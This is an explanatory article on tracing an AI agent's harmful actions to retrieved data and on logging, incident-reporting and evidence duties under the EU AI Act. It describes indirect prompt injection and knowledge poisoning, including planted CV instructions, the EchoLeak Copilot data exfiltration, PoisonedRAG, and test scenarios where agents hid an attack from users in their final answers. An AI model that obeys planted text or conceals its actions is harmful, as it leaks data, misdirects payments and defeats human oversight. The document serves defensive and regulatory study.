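# Logging duties for AI agents and tracing harmful actions to the data they retrieved

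## How can data that an AI agent reads cause a harmful action?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to choose and carry out actions over several steps. It may search a company's files, read web pages and email, and then send a message, change a database or pay a bill. People other than the user wrote much of what the agent reads, and any of those texts can affect what it does next. A single planted passage can therefore cause the agent to misdirect a payment or leak confidential files.

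After an AI agent takes a harmful action, an investigator has to trace it back to the text that contributed to it. Attribution means identifying which input text contributed to an output or action, and how much. It depends on records, some of which exist only because a rule requires them, as the European Union's AI Act does for certain systems. Whether the rules require the records an investigator needs is both a legal and a technical question, and answering it requires some knowledge of how an agent works.

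### One run of an agent

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and an employee asks it to settle this month's invoice from a packaging firm. The agent searches the company's files for the firm and retrieves 50 passages. One of them comes from a supplier page that somebody has altered to show a new bank account. The agent pays the full amount into that account, and the packaging firm receives nothing.

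The employee's request goes first to the harness, the software that runs the agent. The harness builds the model's input, executes its tool calls and usually writes the log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls the harness "scaffolding" and counts it among the possible causes of an incident. For example, a programming agent may fail to fix a bug because the harness didn't pass some of the error messages to the model.

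The harness next retrieves passages from the company's knowledge base, a stored collection of contracts, invoices, emails and supplier pages. In a common design, software has already cut these texts into passages and computed an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. The harness computes an embedding for the request too, ranks the passages by how similar their embeddings are to the request's, and takes the top *k*, here 50. Fetching passages in this way and giving them to the model before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

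Such a ranking measures only similarity of subject, not truth, and it does not account for who wrote a passage unless the designers have added a check for that. The altered page ranks well because it concerns the right supplier and the right topic (bank details).

The harness then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, the 50 passages and usually a description of the available tools. In this case the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a payment tool and fills in an account number and an amount. The harness, not the model, executes the call. The bank's system returns a confirmation, and the harness adds it to the context for the next step. A longer task may repeat this loop dozens of times, with a different context each time.

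Finally, the agent may write a memory, a note that it can retrieve in later sessions. Suppose it saves the new account number under the supplier's name. Even if an employee corrected the supplier page the next morning, the following month's payment would still go to the wrong account, and the altered page would not be in that month's context. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of the same delay. A finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, which lets an outsider plant something in the assistant's memory. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends a vendor because of it.

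### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

In most software, an engineer can stop data from acting as a command. The standard comparison is with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form field and the database runs them. Engineers prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance so that the database can never interpret the field's contents as part of it.

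David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, that no equivalent exists for language models. A model receives one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The harness can distinguish the employee's request from the 50 passages because it obtained them separately, but in the model's input they are all tokens in the same sequence.

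Developers try to restore the distinction by placing markers around outside text and training models to prioritise instructions from the developer and the user. Microsoft (2025) calls its own markers a probabilistic defence, meaning that they make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. David C expects that prompt injection may never be fully cured and recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged outsider can manipulate into acting on the outsider's behalf. On this view, designers should limit what the agent can do rather than rely on the model to ignore malicious text.

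Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave the missing boundary an exact definition. Let a model *g* take two arguments, an instruction and some data. Choose a task *s*, a piece of data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short text that could itself serve as a task. Run the model once with the probe among the data and once with the probe among the instructions. The separation score is the average difference between the two results:

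sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

D measures how far apart two probability distributions over outputs are, and E is the average over many choices of *s*, *d* and *x*. A model that merely joins its two arguments into one string scores zero, because moving the probe changes nothing. The score should be high if a model never executes anything in its data.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so Zverev and colleagues checked models' answers for telltale words. In one of their 9,160 test items, the model has to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch. The paragraph also contains a probe, an inserted request for the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out the request instead of analysing it. Among the cases where the telltale word appears when the probe is in the instructions, their empirical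 score is the share where the word does not appear when the probe is in the data. All the models they tested fell well short of full separation. The definition still applies, although those models are now old.

This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. In another of their examples, a model acting as an email client was told to summarise messages and ignore any requests in them. It still replied to a friendly message about a team event because the message asked for confirmation.

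### Planted instructions and planted facts

In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads as data. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. Almost any material can carry such instructions. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report a test in which they sent two euro cents to a customer of the digital bank Bunq and wrote instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and relayed a phishing message.

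Knowledge poisoning means planting false or malicious texts in a knowledge base or memory so that the agent retrieves them and treats them as true. The payments example above is knowledge poisoning because the altered page contains a wrong account number but no instruction. An attacker could turn it into an injection by adding an instruction for any software reading the page to pay all open invoices to the new account.

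The difference between planted commands and false data matters for defence as well as for investigation. A filter that looks for commands in retrieved text would miss a false number. If a supplier page listed the wrong bank details, even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would pay the wrong party, because its user wants it to use the details on that page. Only a comparison with another source, such as last year's invoices or a telephone call to the supplier, would reveal the error.

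A large knowledge base does not offer much protection either. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) planted five malicious texts, written for each target question, in collections of millions of texts and obtained the chosen answer in 90% of cases. Retrieval selects only a handful of texts for a question, and a text designed for that question only has to rank among them.

### How often planted instructions work

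The success rate of indirect prompt injection varies widely with the model and the attacker's skill. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. Real attackers rarely have that much information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

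The best models have since improved. The security firm Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tests compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic measured no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a broader set of models, including several older ones, and found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended in compromise.

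Results near zero deserve some caution because a test can include only the attacks its makers have. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used groups of cooperating AI agents to devise new attacks, and the strongest of these groups still succeeded against the most robust models. All of these figures also concern planted instructions, so they don't measure how often an agent would accept a false account number that came without any instructions.

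In nearly all of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer concealed it from the user. In one, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and gives the user a harmless-looking inbox summary that omits the email. The final answer is therefore useless as evidence of the attack. A history of tool calls would show what the agent did, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such histories are too long and complex for most people to check.

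### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes a flaw that the research group Aim Labs discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. An outsider could send an employee an email whose text looked like ordinary instructions to its recipient. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and the system retrieved that email, the text could make Copilot take sensitive information from its context and send it to a server outside the company, without the employee clicking on anything. The leak could include anything in the context, such as earlier conversation and retrieved documents.

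The email's text could also make Copilot leave the email out of the sources it cited. An employee reading the answer would then not have seen that it drew on the email, but a record of what Copilot had retrieved would have listed it.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw was made public on 11 June. Microsoft rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none", according to GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public database. Aim Labs knew of no affected customers.

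*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) mentions reports that Microsoft now removes certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content and has added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some settings. These measures restrict what enters the context and how data can leave, but they do not give the model a boundary between data and instructions, and a different route of attack remained possible. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another chain of bugs in Copilot that, according to The Next Web, could expose emails and files after one click. Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, lists those bugs as fully mitigated.

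### What an investigator has to find out

In the payments example, the company probably learns of the problem when the packaging firm asks for its money. The tool call and the bank's confirmation show what the agent did, including the account, the amount and the time. The record should also show which agent acted and on whose authority, which is harder than it sounds. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell one AI agent from another inside customers' accounts, or an authorised agent from a rogue one.

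To establish what the agent had read before it paid, the investigator needs the 50 passages as they were at the time. If the attacker has since restored the old supplier page, the knowledge base will look normal. Any stored memories in the context matter just as much, since the account number may have come from a note written in an earlier session.

The altered page was in the context, but that does not prove it caused the payment. Developers put every passage there to influence the output, and several of the other 49 may contain the correct account. Determining whether the page caused the payment requires a tracing method such as counterfactual replay, which means running the step again without one text to see whether the payment changes.

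The model's inputs and outputs rarely show who planted the text. To find out, the investigator has to check the editing history of the supplier page, login records or the sender of an email.

A log is a time-ordered record of events. A trace connects the events of a single run, so that an investigator can follow a payment back through the model's output to the retrieval that preceded it. The provenance of a text is where it came from, who has changed it and when.

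David C advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input, output and tool use. A company that keeps only its payment records can tell that the money went to the wrong account, but it will have no list of the 50 passages to search for the reason.

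## What does the EU AI Act require agents to log, and from when?

The AI Act would not have required the company in the payments example to keep a list of the 50 passages. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires logs only for high-risk AI systems, and an agent built just to pay suppliers is probably not one. The logging duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

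Those duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both.

### Which agents are high-risk

The Act does not define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider this deliberate. Legislators defined "AI system" by function so that the definition would still apply when designs changed, and agents meet every part of it. Since July 2026, the Act has mentioned agentic AI in one minor place. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, and one code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". This code creates no duties for agents.

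Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on the use its provider intends. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I or a safety component of one, and in either case an outside body must assess the product. Many medical devices fall into this group. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed under each area count.

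The following examples draw on Nannini and colleagues and on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants by their CVs | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment |
| Scores a consumer's creditworthiness | Yes | Annex III lists credit scoring of natural persons |
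| Suggests diagnoses from patient records | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Annex I covers medical devices |
| Scores companies from their balance sheets | No | The credit-scoring entry does not cover companies |
| Summarises meeting notes | No | Not a listed use |
| Reads invoices and triggers payments | No, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness | Not a listed use |

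The payments agent belongs in the last row. It would stay out of scope even if it checked a packaging firm's solvency before paying, because it would be assessing a company. Checking a self-employed supplier's personal finances might bring it into scope, because sole traders count as natural persons.

Adding a human approver doesn't change whether a use is on the high-risk list, but it can matter for the exemption in Article 6(3). A provider can use this exemption to treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. An agent that only files job applications by date could qualify. Ranking the applicants would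 rule the agent out, because using personal data to evaluate people is profiling, and a system that profiles people never gets the exemption. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

A provider also can't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among components. If one component reads CVs, another summarises them and a third sorts the summaries, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat the combination as a single system. The Commission expressly extends this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

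### Agents with no fixed use

Many agents can read email, search files and operate a browser, and their users decide what to do with them. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk category simply by stating a harmless purpose, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the agent.

Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose and the system as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising showed the product ranking job applicants.

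This could bring the payments agent within the Act after all. An agent that the company built only to pay suppliers has a narrow purpose and stays outside the Act. If the company instead bought a general-purpose agent whose seller never ruled out recruitment or credit scoring, the product would be high-risk. On a literal reading of Article 26, the company would have to keep the agent's logs, even though it used the agent only for invoices.

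According to Nannini and colleagues, sellers of such platforms have two safe options. They can exclude high-risk uses by both contract and technical means, or they can design for the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger. If the guidelines keep their present form, sellers will have a strong reason to exclude those uses clearly.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 to collect comments before adopting a final version. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

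### What a high-risk agent must be able to record

Article 12(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. This is a design requirement, so the provider must build the logging function, usually into the harness. Article 12 does not separately require the function to be kept on, but deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which can include that requirement.

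Article 12(2) ties the function to three purposes. It must enable the recording of events relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, meaning a change that can require a new assessment of the system;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, under Article 72;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use, under Article 26(5).

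"Risk" here means risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A diverted payment that costs a company money hardly fits that description, so even if the payments agent were high-risk, its provider could argue that the risk purpose did not require a record of why the payment was diverted. The two monitoring purposes might still require one.

The job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is a better test case, because an agent that ranks applicants is high-risk and a manipulated ranking can treat the other applicants unfairly. Nobody could identify that situation without knowing what the agent had read, so there is a good argument that Article 12(2), as written, requires the logging function to record the CV's text, or at least which file the agent opened. But the article requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and a provider could argue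 that times, scores and error messages are enough. No court will choose between these readings until the duty applies.

### The only list of fields

Article 12(3) does list what a log must contain, but only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a database of wanted people. These systems must record at least:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
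- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

For an agent that retrieves documents, the equivalents would be the knowledge base it searched and the passages it got back. The Act contains no such list for agents, so a provider of a recruitment agent must decide whether to log the search query, the names of the retrieved files, their full text or none of these.

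Even the biometric list would leave gaps if adapted for agents. It requires the log to identify the database searched, but not to keep a copy of its contents at the time. An investigator would learn which knowledge base the agent had searched, but could not see the altered version of a page that an attacker had changed and then restored. The list also covers only inputs that produced a match, so an agent's log might hold the passages it retrieved but no record of a search that failed to find the correct bank details.

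### Explaining the logs and keeping them

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. For a recruitment agent, the instructions might explain to a personnel department which entries record retrievals and tool calls, and how to link them to a particular applicant. Article 13 does not prescribe a log format, so logs from different providers may be incompatible.

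Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires.

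Six months is a short retention period for an agent that keeps memories between sessions. Suppose a recruitment agent reads a manipulated document in January and saves a false note about a university. If the note first causes a rejection in September, the provider may lawfully have deleted the January log. A longer period might be "appropriate" for such an agent, but the Act sets no figure above the minimum. Article 18, by contrast, requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so an investigator may find a complete description of how the agent worked but no log of the session in which it saved the note.

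The provider and the deployer each have to keep only the logs under their control. The provider probably holds most of them if it hosts the agent, and the deployer probably does if it runs the software on its own servers. An agent may also call a language model on one company's servers and a search service on another's, and neither company is necessarily a provider or deployer of the agent.

### When several companies hold parts of the record

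Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply models, tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For example, the provider of a recruitment agent could use this agreement to obtain the search service's record of which CVs it returned for each query.

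However, this provision does not mention logs, so the provider has to think of asking for them. The Act also exempts suppliers that offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. This exemption could cover much retrieval software. A provider that runs such software can usually add its own logging, but has no right to the developers' help.

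Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts another system to a high-risk use. A firm that bought a general office agent and used it to rank job applicants would therefore take on the provider's duties, including the duty to build a logging function. As amended, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to give the new one documentation, technical access and a description of known failures.

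That obligation under Article 25(2) disappears if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Sellers have an incentive to say this, since it also helps them stay out of the high-risk category. The firm could then be responsible for logs that only the seller's harness can write, while the seller has no duty to help. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a related imbalance, in which model providers usually have more expertise and resources but cannot foresee every risk that arises once somebody connects the model to particular tools and data.

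### Monitoring after sale, and fines

Logs also help providers monitor their own products. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check that it still complies with the Act. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. For a recruitment agent, this could mean comparing rejection rates month by month and tracing a sudden change to a new tool.

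The provider must write a monitoring plan. The Commission was supposed to impose a standard template for it, but in July 2026 the European Union replaced the mandatory template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers will have more freedom to fit the plan to their agents, but the deadline for the guidance is only three months before the first high-risk duties start.

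Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that fail to meet their obligations, including building the logging function and keeping the logs. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendment extended this lower maximum to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps, and made breaches of the cooperation and written-agreement duties in Article 25 punishable.

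National authorities will usually enforce these rules. The EU's AI Office enforces them instead when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure. The Office can fine a provider for infringing any applicable provision of the Act and order that data be retained.

### When the duties begin

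Under the original Act, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Separate machinery rules will impose corresponding requirements on AI in machinery, also by August 2028.

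The new dates apply to Article 12 and the related duties in Articles 13, 19, 25 and 26. The amendment did not postpone Article 72, which is in a different chapter. However, Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed Article 6, which defines them. In practice, the provider of a recruitment agent has nothing to monitor under Article 72 before December 2027.

Systems already on the market may be exempt for longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system placed on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, but the July amendment replaced this with the new dates. The amendment also clarified that placing one unit on the market before the cut-off is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. For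 example, a provider that lawfully sells a single copy of a recruitment agent in November 2027 can keep selling it in 2029 without adding a logging function, provided the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Few agents stay the same for two years, since providers replace the underlying model, connect new tools and rewrite the standing instructions. Such an update ends the exemption if it is a "significant change". Recital 177 of the Act equates this in substance with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines and which also matters for every high-risk agent sold after the deadline.

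### When an agent changes after release

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment.

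Ordinary software usually changes through updates that have a date and a version number. An agent can also change when its provider hasn't touched the code, because it may save notes that influence later sessions or combine its tools in ways that nobody tested.

Nannini and colleagues classify such changes by whether the provider anticipated them. Retrieving passages and choosing tools from a documented catalogue are not substantial modifications if the provider tested and documented them in advance. An agent that updates its model's weights (the numbers set during training) from what it encounters in use may count as substantially modified. They find gradual drift the hardest to classify, for instance when accumulated memories shift what an agent does or when the agent combines its tools to go beyond its documented uses.

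European product law gives little guidance on drift. The Commission's general guide to product rules asks whether a software change altered the product's function, type or performance in an unforeseen way, whether it changed the hazard or raised the risk, and whether somebody made the modified product available again. Nannini and colleagues point out that this test suits discrete software updates. When an agent's memory grows over six months, there is no obvious moment of modification, and nobody makes the agent available again.

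They propose to solve this by versioning an agent's running state. At set intervals, the provider would save a snapshot of the agent's tool catalogue, its memory and the policies that govern its actions, and compare the agent's behaviour with what the conformity assessment covered. Drift beyond a set threshold would trigger a review.

Suppose a recruitment agent starts rejecting applicants who have no driving licence in April. The snapshot from 1 March contains nothing about licences, but the one from 1 April contains a note that all candidates need a licence, saved after a recruiter's remark about a delivery job. The tools and policies are the same in both snapshots, so the provider can focus on the memory and check whether it foresaw notes of this kind in its assessment. Without the snapshots, the provider might attribute the rejections to the model's normal variation.

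These two snapshots would miss a note that the agent wrote on 5 March and deleted on 20 March. A snapshot of the whole memory also does not show which notes the agent had in its context when it rejected a particular person. To find that out, the provider would need the log of the individual run.

Article 12(2) makes detecting substantial modifications one of the purposes of logging, which gives a textual basis for requiring some record of such changes. Nannini and colleagues go further and argue that providers cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents whose drift they cannot trace. This is their interpretation, not a ruling. They presented it in April 2026 as the current legal position, but because of the postponement it can take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

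### The two logging standards

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

Two standards deal with logs. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 specifies how to record an AI system's operational events for audit and traceability. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14.

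Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains how the international and European standards fit together. Under a cooperation agreement in operation since 1991, the international body ISO leads where experts already agree on the technical approach, and its European counterpart CEN builds on the result. ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical specification. The European standard refers to it and adds an annex that maps the European standard's clauses to the Act. This mapping allows a presumption of conformity. A provider who followed only the international standard would have a good technical argument but no such presumption.

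By June 2026, according to Smith, ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft, the last stage before publication, and prEN 18229-1 had entered its enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The latest official count is in the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026. By then the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, and were still developing all the others. They had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Nannini and colleagues report that the target for completing the set is the end of 2026.

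The Commission must also issue guidelines for providers on the requirements themselves, including Article 12. Its May draft covers only classification and leaves those guidelines for later. In July the European Union widened their scope to include deployers' duties under Article 26, which would include keeping logs, but set no deadline for that part. Nannini and colleagues found no AI Office guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026, apart from a page of answers presented as preliminary thinking.

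### Should the Act have named the fields?

Apart from its rule on biometric systems, Article 12 does not specify which fields a log must contain or who must write them. The only record of an agent's actions can therefore come from its provider's own harness, and Article 12 does not require later changes to the log to be detectable.

The defence is that a law should specify the result and leave the method to documents that experts can revise more easily. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before language-model agents were in wide use. A list of fields from that time might have covered a system's inputs and outputs but left out tool calls and stored memories, and providers could have complied with it while recording nothing useful about an agent. Biometric identification was easier to legislate for because every use consists of somebody comparing an image with a database and checking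 the result.

Nannini and colleagues also derive specific records from the Act's general duties. They derive two records: a log for the duty of human oversight in Article 14, and an audit trail for the cybersecurity requirements. The log covers each proposed action, the person notified, that person's decision and reasons, and the outcome. The audit trail covers tool calls, permissions, data accessed and results. "Data accessed" comes close to the list of 50 passages, but a file name would satisfy it without preserving the text.

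Gardhouse and colleagues are less confident in this arrangement. They argue that the Act gives providers wide discretion and that industry's large role in writing the standards could weaken the limits on agents. The Future Society, a policy organisation where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, concluded in 2025 that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

The case for naming at least a few fields is stronger for logs than for most of the Act's other requirements. An authority can test a system to check its provider's accuracy claims, but it may discover that a provider logged too little only after an incident, when nobody can recover the missing passages. A standard could close this gap without amending the Act by requiring agents to record the identity and text of what they retrieve. If the logging standard is late again, the Commission can adopt common specifications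 instead. Without either, from December 2027 each provider will have to decide for itself what Article 12 requires, and an authority may disagree only after something has gone wrong.

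## What must be reported, preserved and investigated after a serious incident?

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system that causes serious harm to report the incident to a national authority, usually within 15 days, and investigate the causes. The provider must also tell the authority before changing the system in any way that could obscure those causes. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it binds nobody yet because no system legally counts as high-risk.

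### What counts as a serious incident

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would treat damage to property as serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. This test suits a machine or a building better than a bank balance. Even if the payments agent were high-risk, its provider could argue that a diverted payment does not damage property at all.

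For most office agents, breaches of fundamental rights are the more relevant ground for reporting. The draft would limit reporting to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, and one of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. A planted document that made an agent reject every woman would therefore probably trigger a report, while an instruction hidden in a CV that gained one applicant an interview probably would not.

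The provider must also consider whether the AI system caused the harm. Under the draft, an incident is a cause if the harm would not have occurred in its concrete form without the incident, and indirect effects count. For example, a wrong analysis of a medical image may lead a doctor to choose a harmful treatment. This test resembles counterfactual replay, but it links the malfunction to the harm rather than a text to the agent's action. A provider that knows its agent wrongly rejected the women must therefore report even if it does not know which document was responsible.

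None of the draft's examples involves an attacker. The draft excludes harm that results from unexpected use or errors by users, but an outsider who alters a document is not a user, so the provider should not be able to rely on this exclusion.

### How long the provider has

The reporting deadline depends on the harm. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Commission has a separate reporting template with similar deadlines, summarised in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

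| Harm | High-risk systems, Article 73 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, template |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | Not listed |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

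These deadlines are maximums. Under Article 73, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident. If a person has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

Suppose an outsider alters a page in a recruitment agent's knowledge base so that it describes a job as closed to women, and the agent starts rejecting female applicants. The employer, which is the deployer, notices on 7 February 2028 and must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the employer, which may have no access to the harness or its logs.

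The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Article 73 does not specify when the deployer's knowledge counts, so a careful provider would report by 22 February. If it does not yet know how the page changed, it can send an incomplete report and add the rest later. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

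The deadline could shrink to two days if the agent rejected women in several countries, because this could be a widespread infringement. That is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across borders, for instance when the same company commits the same breach in at least three member states at once. Under the draft guidance, the breach must also qualify as a serious incident.

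Other laws already require some companies to report the same events. Under Article 73(9), a provider with equivalent duties elsewhere must report only breaches of fundamental rights for its Annex III systems. The draft applies this exemption to financial institutions, which report major computer incidents under an EU law called DORA. It also exempts all AI in critical infrastructure, because other laws require operators there to give warning within 24 hours. That seems too broad, since Article 73(9) covers only providers that are themselves subject to the other law, and an outside software vendor may not be.

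### Keeping the evidence while stopping the harm

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that "may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes".

In its draft, the European Commission interprets this broadly to include any change that could impair the later assessment, such as software updates, new settings, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. Another factor in the draft is whether a change affects anyone's ability to reconstruct the sequence of events.

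An agent's provider could breach this rule with an ordinary repair. Deleting the altered page would remove the main evidence and perhaps its editing history. Rebuilding the search index could do as much damage, even if the page survived. The index holds the embeddings of all the passages, and a rebuild may split the texts in different places or use a newer embedding model. A page that ranked 12th during the incident might then rank 60th. An investigator who repeated the search and checked only the top 50 results would wrongly conclude that the agent had never retrieved it.

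Leaving everything in place would not work either, because the agent would continue to reject women or, in the payments example, send the next invoice's money to the thief. A running agent may also change the evidence by saving new notes or overwriting old ones.

Article 73 requires the provider only to inform the authorities of such a change, not to wait for their permission. It can send a short notice and make the repair on the same day. The payments company is under no such duty, but it would still do well to protect the evidence in this order:

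1. Switch off the payment tool, which stops further losses without touching any text.
2. Copy the altered page and its editing history, the index, the agent's memory, the logs and the harness's settings, and note the exact model version.
3. Exclude the page and any note derived from it from retrieval, without deleting them.
4. Run tests on the copy, with the real payment tool disconnected.

The last precaution is easy to overlook, but an investigator who replays the step on the live system could pay the thief a second time, and the agent might save a new note about it.

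The draft guidance could delay the first step. Switching off a tool changes the system's configuration, so on the Commission's broad reading the provider of a high-risk agent might have to notify the authorities before an emergency stop. Article 73 itself restricts only investigations, so it can be read to allow the provider to stop the harm first. The final guidance could make this explicit.

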